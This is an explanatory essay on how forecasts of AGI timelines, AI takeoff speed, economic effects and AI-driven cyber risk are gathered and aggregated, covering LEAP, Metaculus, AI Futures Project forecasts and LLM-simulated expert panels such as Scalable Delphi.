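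Forecasters on Metaculus, a website anyone can join, expect AGI much sooner than either group of experts. According to Sarma and colleagues, the site's forecasts for "weak" and "strong" AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even where the definition includes robotics. That puts AGI around 2030, some twenty years before LEAP's median, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. LEAP's definition is harder to meet in another way, since it covers every non-physical occupation and requires a majority of the panel to agree.

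Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones when it calculates the community's forecast. This keeps the community's forecast up to date, but people who still believe a forecast they entered years ago gradually lose influence unless they return to confirm it. If people who follow AI closely both update more often and expect faster progress, the community's date will move earlier even if nobody changes their mind. Forecasters who expect fast progress would lose influence in the same way if they didn't return.

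### Did the fast forecasters know more?

A few LEAP questions have had early answers, and so far progress has been faster than the median panellist expected. One question was about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks an AI system can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In Wave 8, FRI asked for the longest task that any system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

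On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and only 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast, with more than seven months left in the year.

The median expert also expected systems to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. To grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the time horizon would have to double about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. So the experts seem to have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, unless the median answers to the two questions came from experts with different views.

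An earlier miss was larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers Wave 4, from late 2025, in which panellists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, four or five years early. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030, which now looks more reasonable than the expert median.

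A reader commenting on FRI's post thought the jump was less impressive than it sounded. The test had only 15 problems. The best four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added two to the number that AI had collectively solved. This is a fair point about the science, but it doesn't make the forecast any more accurate, because FRI had asked about the best single score.

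FRI had seen forecasters underestimate AI progress in the 2022 tournament too, but forecasts of AI benchmarks aren't always too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a different survey and finds that the median forecasts were mostly accurate. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the median was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

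As with the experts in the 2022 tournament, the fast forecasters may have been right because they knew more or because they always expect rapid change. One way to tell is to look at people who probably had inside information. If staff at AI companies had seen evidence that outsiders lacked, the industry group in LEAP should have forecast faster progress. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups of experts, few of them statistically significant. However, only 20 of the 76 people in the industry group worked for one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), so the group's median could easily have hidden a difference between them and everyone else.

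Past accuracy is little help either. Murphy and colleagues compared the public panellists' forecasts with how accurate those panellists had been in other studies. The more accurate panellists tended to expect slower progress in drug discovery and self-driving taxis but more investment in AI, though all the correlations were weak. FRI plans to do a similar check within LEAP by looking at what the people who were most accurate on the short-range questions believe about the long run.

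People who expect AGI to arrive late can also reply that they never based their forecasts on test scores. A sceptic may expect AI to solve programming problems soon and still think it will struggle for decades with jobs where nobody can specify the task in advance or check the answer.

Whether this reply works depends on what the sceptic predicted. In the earlier panel with two equal camps, a test result that was twice as likely under the fast camp's theory as under the slow camp's would move the odds between them from 1:1 to 2:1 and raise the chance of advanced AI by 2035 from 40% to 53%. If the slow camp had considered the result just as likely, neither figure would change. An organiser can make this calculation only by keeping the camps' forecasts separate, because a published median of 2051 doesn't show which half of the panel the new evidence supports.

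Forecasters who expect rapid AI progress have been right in some disagreements about benchmarks, but nobody can yet check their dates for AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, finds that every group of forecasters it looked at has shortened its estimates in recent years, but that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. The groups have moved towards the views of the minority who already expected AGI early. That is a reason to take such a minority seriously, though Sarma and colleagues stress that the field has no resolved forecasts against which to calibrate its dates.

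### A date without its reasons

Even an accurate median can misrepresent the forecasters it summarizes. On 23 February 2026, FRI published Wave 5 of LEAP with a short blog post. One question concerned ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat those 2024 forecasts by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In the post, FRI called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

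Good Judgment, the company through which FRI recruits its superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the post left out the most important part of the full report, that many forecasters thought the milestone would mean little. Some noted that the test includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, where AI benefits from having more data. Others pointed out that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024 and that AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

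One respondent also observed that ForecastBench tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass by luck. If a system that isn't quite good enough has a 5% chance of passing each time, and the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in 26 tests is 74%. A superforecaster could therefore answer 2028 without believing that AI will be the better forecaster by then. Another respondent took the opposite view, writing that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI".

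Good Judgment sells forecasts made by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter. Its complaint is also somewhat overstated, because FRI did say in its post, just before it called superforecasters bullish, that people disagreed about the significance of the achievement. But the post left out their reasons, which FRI had collected and printed in the full report. "Bullish" was also a poor description of people who expected an early date partly because they distrusted the test.

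## Averaging forecasts of AI takeoff speed

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from one high level of capability to a much higher one, and its speed is measured by how long that takes. Forecasters often date its start to when AI can do AI research without human help, and its end to the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work. A takeoff forecast therefore contains two dates, and each forecaster uses a theory of how AI research works to connect them.

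Suppose three experts give these dates.

| Expert | Automated AI research | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2048 | 20 years |
| B | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| C | 2045 | 2046 | 1 year |
| Median | 2035 | 2046 | 1 year |
| Mean | 2036 | 2043 | 7.3 years |

The median start and end dates are 11 years apart, but none of the experts expects an 11-year gap. The median start date, 2035, is B's, and the median end date, 2046, is C's. B and C both expect takeoff to last one year, but they disagree by a decade about when it starts. The mean dates are at least consistent with the mean gap of 7.3 years, but none of the experts expects that gap either.

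For a single date, a histogram of everyone's answers would show the split. Here, two histograms aren't enough. If A had paired 2028 with 2036, B 2035 with 2046, and C 2045 with 2048, both histograms would look the same, but the gaps would be 8, 11 and 3 years. The missing information is the covariance between the two dates:

Var(gap) = Var(first date) + Var(second date) − 2 Cov(first date, second date)

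Each histogram gives one of the variances, but calculating the covariance requires linked answers. The gaps have a standard deviation of 9 years in the table and 3.3 years in the re-paired panel.

### Does AI research feed on itself?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* gives the reasoning behind a gap like B's or C's. Soon after AI can do AI research, companies could run automated researchers that outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude. These would build AI that is even better at research. Because this loop can run on software alone, it needn't wait for new chip factories.

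Expert A could accept that AI will automate research in 2028 and still expect a slow takeoff. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and a million automated researchers would still have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a related disagreement. Some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

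Small differences in these assumptions greatly change the gap. Suppose superintelligence is ten doublings of ability away when AI takes over research, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, all ten take 3.2 years, but if each takes 30% more, they take 43 years. Averaging the two assumptions gives doublings that always take a year and a takeoff of ten years, a view that neither camp holds.

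### Keeping the two dates together

The simplest fix is to ask for the gap directly. In the example, the organisers would get 20, 1 and 1, and could publish all three. But a panellist may think the gap depends on when takeoff starts, since companies in 2045 might have far more computing power for AI than companies in 2028. That panellist's single answer would then mix several scenarios.

A conditional question, such as "If AI can do AI research without human help in 2030, when will superintelligence arrive?", gives all three experts the same scenario, so their answers differ mainly because of their theories. The question is harder for expert C, who expects automated research in 2045. She has to imagine that AI research turned out to be much easier than she thinks, which might also change her view of what comes next. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for another reason,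 which is that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They want forecasters to say how AI would develop under different investment or diplomatic choices.

Organisers can also publish each forecaster's answers as a row, as in the table. This takes almost no effort and lets readers calculate any gap, including ones the organisers didn't think of. In a small panel, though, colleagues might recognise an expert by an unusual pair of dates, so organisers may need to ask permission or round the answers.

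### Questions about acceleration

The Forecasting Research Institute designed Wave 4 of LEAP to draw out forecasts about AI speeding up AI research, but the results it highlights are indirect signs of such a speed-up. The median expert expected large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by 2030, about 17% a year. For leading AI companies, the median forecast of market value per employee rose from $14.2 million to $20 million by 2030 and $32 million by 2040. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer full-time staff would each be worth $10 billion.

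We can learn little about takeoff from these medians because people with opposite theories can give the same figure. FRI reports that panellists disagreed deeply in their written rationales even where their forecasts pointed in the same direction. Some attributed high valuations and data-centre construction to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies increase their revenue without hiring. One person's forecast could also span a wide range. The median expert saw a 25% chance that value per employee would be $13 million or less in 2026, and a 25% chance that it would be at least $21 million, a figure above the median for 2030.

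Wave 8 asked when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives neither a median nor a spread for this question. The dates it does give are not a reliable basis for estimating takeoff speed, because the medians may come from different people. The median forecasts were that AI would manage eight-hour software tasks by 2030 and that AGI, if it arrives this century, would arrive in 2050. The 20-year gap between them has the same flaw as the 11 years in the example.

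A smaller survey included a question closer to takeoff speed. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with FRI in which 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. The survey measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms. For example, doubling computing power and halving the amount that algorithms need for the same result quadruples effective compute. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

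The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants then supposed that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing such a result would settle most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration.

The medians support this only if individual participants gave both median answers. If an expert answered 20% and 20.5%, and gave acceleration a 5% chance if AI did not reach that level, she would have to be 97% sure that AI would reach it for her answers to be consistent. A superforecaster who answered 8% and 18%, and also said 5% without it, would be only 23% sure. Some experts may have been that confident, or the two expert medians may have come from different people. The only way to find out is to check how each participant's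 forecast changed, which FRI's full write-up shows.

The groups' forecasts diverged again when they were asked to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The expert forecasters then thought a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. This condition is closer to the start of takeoff in the example, so it better tests whether people hold rival theories, and the divergence suggests that they do.

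Participants disagreed even more about the consequences. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. For each event, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they supposed that progress became three or even ten times as fast, so the gap remained.

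The rationales suggest that the two groups imagined different scenarios. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and thought technical and physical barriers and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes. METR calls the results only suggestive because just 18 people took part and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude.

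### Economic growth after rapid progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put conditional questions to a larger group: 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants forecast the US economy both without conditions and assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days.

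The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median was 10%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 6.7% to 20%. The table shows forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) in the five years leading up to 2050. The last column gives the medians of participants' 10th and 90th percentiles.

| Group | Median forecast, all things considered | Median forecast after rapid progress | Range after rapid progress |
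|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

If an organiser had asked only for the forecast in the second column, the groups' answers would have differed by no more than half a point. Their forecasts after rapid progress differ by up to 1.8 points.

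The ranges in the last column also hide some disagreement, because a few people with extreme forecasts can't move a median. When Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each economist's answers and pooled these linearly, the 90th percentile for 2050 rose from 7% to 8.4%. They think the medians are probably more accurate and use the pool to show how much people disagree. But they capped growth at 10% in the pool so that outliers wouldn't dominate the variance. They report that some AI experts expected growth well above that. These are presumably the people who expect the fastest takeoff. Other researchers have discussed growth of around 30% a year if AI automates both production and research, and the cap makes a forecast of 30% count the same as one of 10%.

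Employment forecasts show the same pattern. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% now. The pooled forecast gives about a one-in-seven chance that the share will be below 45%, which would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

The written rationales mostly concern how quickly the economy can absorb new technology. Economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. One participant thought rapid progress could bring faster cycles of innovation, but that costly retooling and unreliable AI might still hold back growth.

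Karger and colleagues used the forecasts to test a claim by the economist Tom Cunningham that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. They split the variance in the economists' forecasts into four parts. For growth by 2030, the shares are:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
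| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists that arises from differences between scenarios | 0.3% |

The 16.1% is more than fifty times the 0.3%, so Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, an economist who gives it a 20% chance should expect only 0.13 points more growth than one who gives it 6.7%. But in the rapid scenario, the middle half of the economists' median forecasts for 2030 ran from 2.9% to 4.5%.

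This result is weaker evidence about takeoff than it appears, because disagreement about takeoff would be counted in the 16.1%. Two economists can both assume that AI reaches the rapid scenario by 2030, while one expects it to stop there and the other expects it to keep improving itself for another twenty years. Their forecasts for 2050 would differ because of their views on AI, but the calculation would count the difference as disagreement within a scenario. For the share of adults in the workforce, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 11.6% of the variance in 2030 and 39.7% in 2050. Disagreement about AI after 2030 could explain this increase, but so could economic theories, which also diverge more over longer periods.

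Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have taken the same label to mean different abilities, but think the effect was limited because the rationales were broadly consistent. They also say the survey may have missed people with the most extreme beliefs about rapid progress. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted (about 3%) finished it. A conditional question about AI itself, such as how capable it will be in 2035 if the rapid scenario arrives in 2030, would separate the two kinds of disagreement.

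### Three forecasters, one model

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its authors' forecasts separately. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

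The group's latest update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), adds a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead. Each forecaster predicts when the automated coder will arrive, then AI that can match or beat the best human specialists at almost any mental work, and then superintelligence. They use the same computer model but choose their own settings, then adjust the results for whatever they think the model leaves out.

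A simplified version shows how a reader can trace a disagreement to a single number. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain is the speedup minus 1, so it must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A reader who prefers the 3.5-month doubling time suggested by surveys of Anthropic's employees would get 15 months.

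Each simulation of the full model produces a date for every milestone, and therefore a takeoff length. When Halstead decided that the model's probability of an early automated coder was too high, he reweighted whole simulations, which kept the dates within each simulation together. He lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

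Halstead also changed the length of the simulated takeoffs. The model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research, which could shorten a long takeoff, so he capped each one at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. A simulated takeoff of twelve years would then have only an even chance of lasting more than five. He also thought real research might have bottlenecks that the model lacks, so with 25% probability he stretched any takeoff shorter than six months to six months. Lifland made takeoff faster than the model predicts, mainly because he expects AI to speed up hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. An average of their final dates would hide both their agreement about hardware research and the bottlenecks that Halstead added.

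The three published forecasts aren't independent opinions, however. Kokotajlo chose his five-month doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Any mistake in the shared model also affects everyone who uses it. Until this update, the model left out the time needed to train new AI systems before they can benefit from better algorithms. Adding that time made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

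Kokotajlo predicted the date of the automated coder in three ways, using programmers' speed, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, and got nearly the same date each time. He took this as a reason to be slightly more confident, but it is a modest reason because he estimated the inputs for all three himself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the authors may have subconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

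None of the three forecasters represents people who think the whole approach is wrong, so their disagreement about how strong the feedback in AI research will be is only among people who take a strong effect seriously. LEAP's panel is much broader, but its forecasts leave out the connection between the dates. The forecasts also aren't directly comparable, because the AI Futures forecasters now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. Earlier, they were unclear about this, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite of what their published notes implied, so the three colleagues had been answering slightly different questions.

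### When an average is enough

Suppose a government plans to run a monitoring office throughout takeoff, at $10 million a year, and trusts the three experts equally. The office would cost $200 million if A is right and $10 million if B or C is. The expected cost is $73 million, or $10 million times the mean gap of 7.3 years. The mean gives the expected cost because the cost is proportional to the gap, even though no expert expects a gap of 7.3 years. The median gap of one year would lead to a budget of $10 million, far too little if A is right.

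Suppose the government needs three years to build a safeguard against superintelligence and wants to know whether it can wait to start until AI has automated AI research. Waiting looks safe given either the 11 years between the median dates or the mean gap of 7.3 years. But B and C both expect a gap of only one year, and if they are right, the safeguard would come two years too late.

Averaging across rival theories is still useful here if the government averages the right quantity. If it trusts the experts equally, the chance of less than three years' warning is two in three. Suppose building the safeguard early costs $300 million and being caught without it costs $1 billion. Waiting then has an expected cost of at least $667 million, so the government should build early, as it should whenever it gives the fast theory more than a 30% chance of being right. An official can debate that 30%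 threshold with advisers from both camps, but she can't do the same with the 11-year gap, because neither camp's theory predicts it.

The same calculation applies to plans that start when a warning sign appears. Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers rethink slow timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. If expert A's forecast is right, that sign would leave plenty of time to build the safeguard. The sign would have to appear at least two years before full automation to leave the three years the government needs under B's and C's forecasts.

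## Panels of people and language models estimating cyber risk

An estimate of cyber risk, like a forecast of takeoff, combines several related answers. The expected yearly damage from one type of attack is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In December 2025, a team led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, estimated how AI changes these numbers. The team used a variant of the Delphi method that doesn't ask experts to agree, then had a language model simulate the experts.

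### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) used it to forecast geopolitical events, and report that it did well against an equally weighted average of forecasts and a prediction market. The cyber team followed the version in Hemming, Burgman and colleagues' *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

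In IDEA, experts start by researching each question alone. They give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and their best guess, and then say how confident they are that the truth lies between the first two. An expert might answer 20%, 50% and 30%, with 70% confidence. In Cooke's classical model, the confidence is fixed at 90% and experts give a range to match, which they tend to make too narrow. IDEA lets experts choose their confidence to try to reduce that error.

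The experts then discuss each other's estimates and reasons, focusing on where they disagree most. Afterwards each expert answers again in private, and the organisers combine the second answers with a formula.

The organisers stop there, however widely the estimates differ. A tired dissenter therefore can't end the process sooner by giving in, as she might on a panel seeking consensus. But she has to defend her view in conversation, so she is less anonymous than in a Delphi.

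### Nine experts on ransomware

For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to join a panel, and nine accepted. The panel estimated how AI would affect ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, considering ten quantities that included the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the damage, and the chance of success at several stages.

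The experts estimated each quantity at five levels of AI ability, which the organisers defined by problems from standard security tests. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of the question: if this is the hardest problem an AI can reliably solve, what is the value of the quantity? Four numbers for each of ten quantities at five levels come to 200 numbers per expert per round.

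Between the rounds, superforecasters ran an online workshop and questioned the experts' reasons. Murray and colleagues published a summary of the arguments on both sides. Some experts thought AI would bring few new criminals into ransomware, because the main barrier is gaining the trust of an established group, which takes more than technical skill. Others expected newcomers to manage without a group.

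To combine the nine sets of answers into one risk figure, the organisers then fitted a probability distribution to each answer and ran many random simulations. Each simulation took all its numbers from one randomly chosen expert. Suppose expert A expects 10 attackers with a 10% chance of success, and expert B expects 40 with a 50% chance. If each attacker tries once, A expects one successful attack and B expects 20, for an average of 10.5. Averaging each quantity first would give 25 attackers with a 30% chance, or 7.5 successes, and would pair A's view of one quantity with B's view of another.

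The result is a linear pool of the experts' views of total risk, so each of the nine experts contributes a ninth of the simulations. The mean damage was above the 75th percentile of the simulations. One or two experts with very high estimates could have caused this, but so could long upper tails in everyone's answers. A chart of each expert's total would show which.

Experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this person ignored the baseline. Another gave the same figure for all five levels of ability. That could be a mistake, or the expert could sincerely believe that technical ability isn't what limits attackers on that point. Readers could tell which from a written rationale, but the experts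 left 13% of their rationales blank.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's mean gave wider ranges. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts and averaged 0.38. They treat a high correlation as a sign of good judgment, because someone whose equally informed colleagues disagree with her should be less certain. But an informed dissenter could reasonably give a narrow range far from the mean, and this measure would not distinguish her from someone overconfident. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assumes equal access to information.

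Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, analysed the experts' individual answers and found that the spread fell by only about a quarter in the second round.

### Five specialists played by one model

A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the team used simulated experts for the other eight of its nine scenarios. A language model wrote profiles of five cybersecurity specialists, each with a background, a focus and a way of approaching problems. The team gave each profile to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with the baseline figures and a description of the test problem. The team ran only one round because a second round with feedback had not significantly changed the quality of the estimates in early trials.

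On the ransomware scenario, which both panels estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply, so if two quantities are each 70% too low, the total is too low by a factor of 11. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's. If the human panel is right, the simulated panel's estimates for the other eight scenarios are probably too low as well.

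The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. The human panel's distributions developed longer tails as the AI became more capable, and people seem to have become less sure as the question moved further from anything they had seen. The simulated panel's distributions showed no clear pattern.

Narrow ranges can even make a risk appear to fall. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the team used a distribution whose mean is

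mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest possible. If a baseline has a = 10, m = 20 and b = 120, the mean is 35. A simulated expert who keeps the most likely value at 20 but narrows the range to 15–25 lowers the mean to 20, a fall of 43%. In two of the nine scenarios, the model implied that the AI available in late 2025 reduced the total risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to such narrow ranges and partly to rationales that described AI tools as a hindrance to skilled attackers.

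### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz published their fuller simulation in February 2026. Fritz also co-authored the December study. Their panel has five personas, including a threat analyst, a compliance officer and a researcher on AI security. Each receives the same briefing and gives an estimate with a rationale. Another copy of the model acts as mediator and summarises the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement, without identifying which persona gave which answer. The personas then revise their answers.

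Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel's accuracy on three security benchmarks for which other researchers had already measured AI systems' success rates. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, and the correlation with the true results was between 0.91 and 0.98. Predicting the mean of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. On the one benchmark old enough for the models to have seen in training, their errors were about three to four times as large when they answered from memory, so they weren't just repeating published scores.

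This is good evidence that the models can use a briefing, but it is little evidence about the Delphi part of the method, because Lorenz and Fritz used a single round in these tests and so didn't measure whether feedback makes the answers better or worse. The personas' ranges also contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Estimating a missing score from a table of similar scores is also much easier than estimating how many criminals a new AI system would attract.

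The researchers compared the simulated panels with three human studies on questions without known answers. GPT-5.1's average answer was 5 points from that of one human panel in an earlier SaferAI study, but that study's two panels were 16.6 points apart, which makes the match with one of them less impressive. Bamber and colleagues' specialists gave a median estimate of about 120 mm of sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming, while both models gave about 65 mm.

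In the ransomware study, the models' estimates matched the experts' well on probabilities but not always on quantities. At the highest level of AI ability, the median estimate of the number of attackers was 30 for the human experts, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. Yet the two models' rationales listed the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. Similar rationales can therefore accompany very different numbers, and varied rationales wouldn't prove that a panel's numbers are independent.

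### Do the personas disagree for reasons of their own?

Five estimates are worth five opinions only if their errors are unrelated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging n estimates reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With five personas and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of independent forecasters is 1.2. One way to measure this correlation is to check whether the five personas miss the same hidden benchmark score in the same direction. If they usually do, the personas are repeating one model's view.

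The available evidence suggests that changing the persona affects estimates less than changing the model. On the ransomware questions, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points and the difference between models fell to 4.4. In the earlier SaferAI study, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas changed the average answer by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

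Whether simulated panels converge faster than people depends on the model, as Lorenz and Fritz's measure of the spread within each panel shows.

| Panel on the ransomware questions | Spread in round 1 | Spread in round 2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine human experts | 0.73 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Five personas, Opus 4.1 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 61% |
| Five personas, GPT-5.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20% |

The Opus panel lost more than twice as large a share of its spread as the people did, although Lorenz and Fritz describe these drops as similar. The GPT panel lost slightly less, but its spread was already very small. About half of the models' rationales mentioned the panel's mean or other feedback, compared with 0.6% of the people's. Feedback may influence people without their mentioning it, but the models' numbers and rationales both suggest that the feedback itself moved the Opus panel's estimates.

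### An outlier who gave in

One question shows how this can affect a minority. The briefing stated that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The question asked for the average ransom, by which the organisers meant the average among victims who pay. On each model, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, while one started from $550,000, as the human experts had. The majority's reading was unintended but reasonable given the wording.

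The mediator told the Opus panel that the mean for the lowest level of AI ability was $254,000 and that one expert was notably higher. The mediator couldn't explain why, because none of the Opus rationales mentioned the multiplication. The one persona with the intended reading cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 and commented, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." On GPT-5.1, the corresponding persona kept its estimate and explained that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

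The same persona, a specialist in defending networks, dissented on both models. This would happen one time in five if the profiles made no difference, so it is only weak evidence that a profile can lead to a different reading. The evidence is clearer that the dissent survived on the model with an explicit statement of its cause.

Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. Every persona's first estimate was then within 6% of $550,000. Organisers of a human panel can rarely repeat a study this way, since a three-round Delphi typically takes three or four months. One run of the ransomware study took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Opus 4.1. People who return to a question may also stick to their earlier answers, but personas in a new run have none.

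When a panel is rerun with new data, its estimate can change partly by chance. After Lorenz and Fritz added recent measurements to the sea-level briefing, GPT-5.1's median for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 mm, although the new measurements differed from the earlier trend by less than half a millimetre in total. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the change is right. Several reruns with the old briefing would show how much of it was chance.

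They recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by disagreement between different models, since the final spread within a panel is too narrow. Mixing models would also make it less likely that one model's misreading becomes the majority view. But models trained on much of the same text may still share errors, and they all receive the same briefing. A human security specialist can tell a panel about an unpublished incident. A simulated specialist's 20 years of experience are invented, so the organisers could run the panel a hundred times, for about $1,100, without learning of such an incident unless someone had put it in the briefing.
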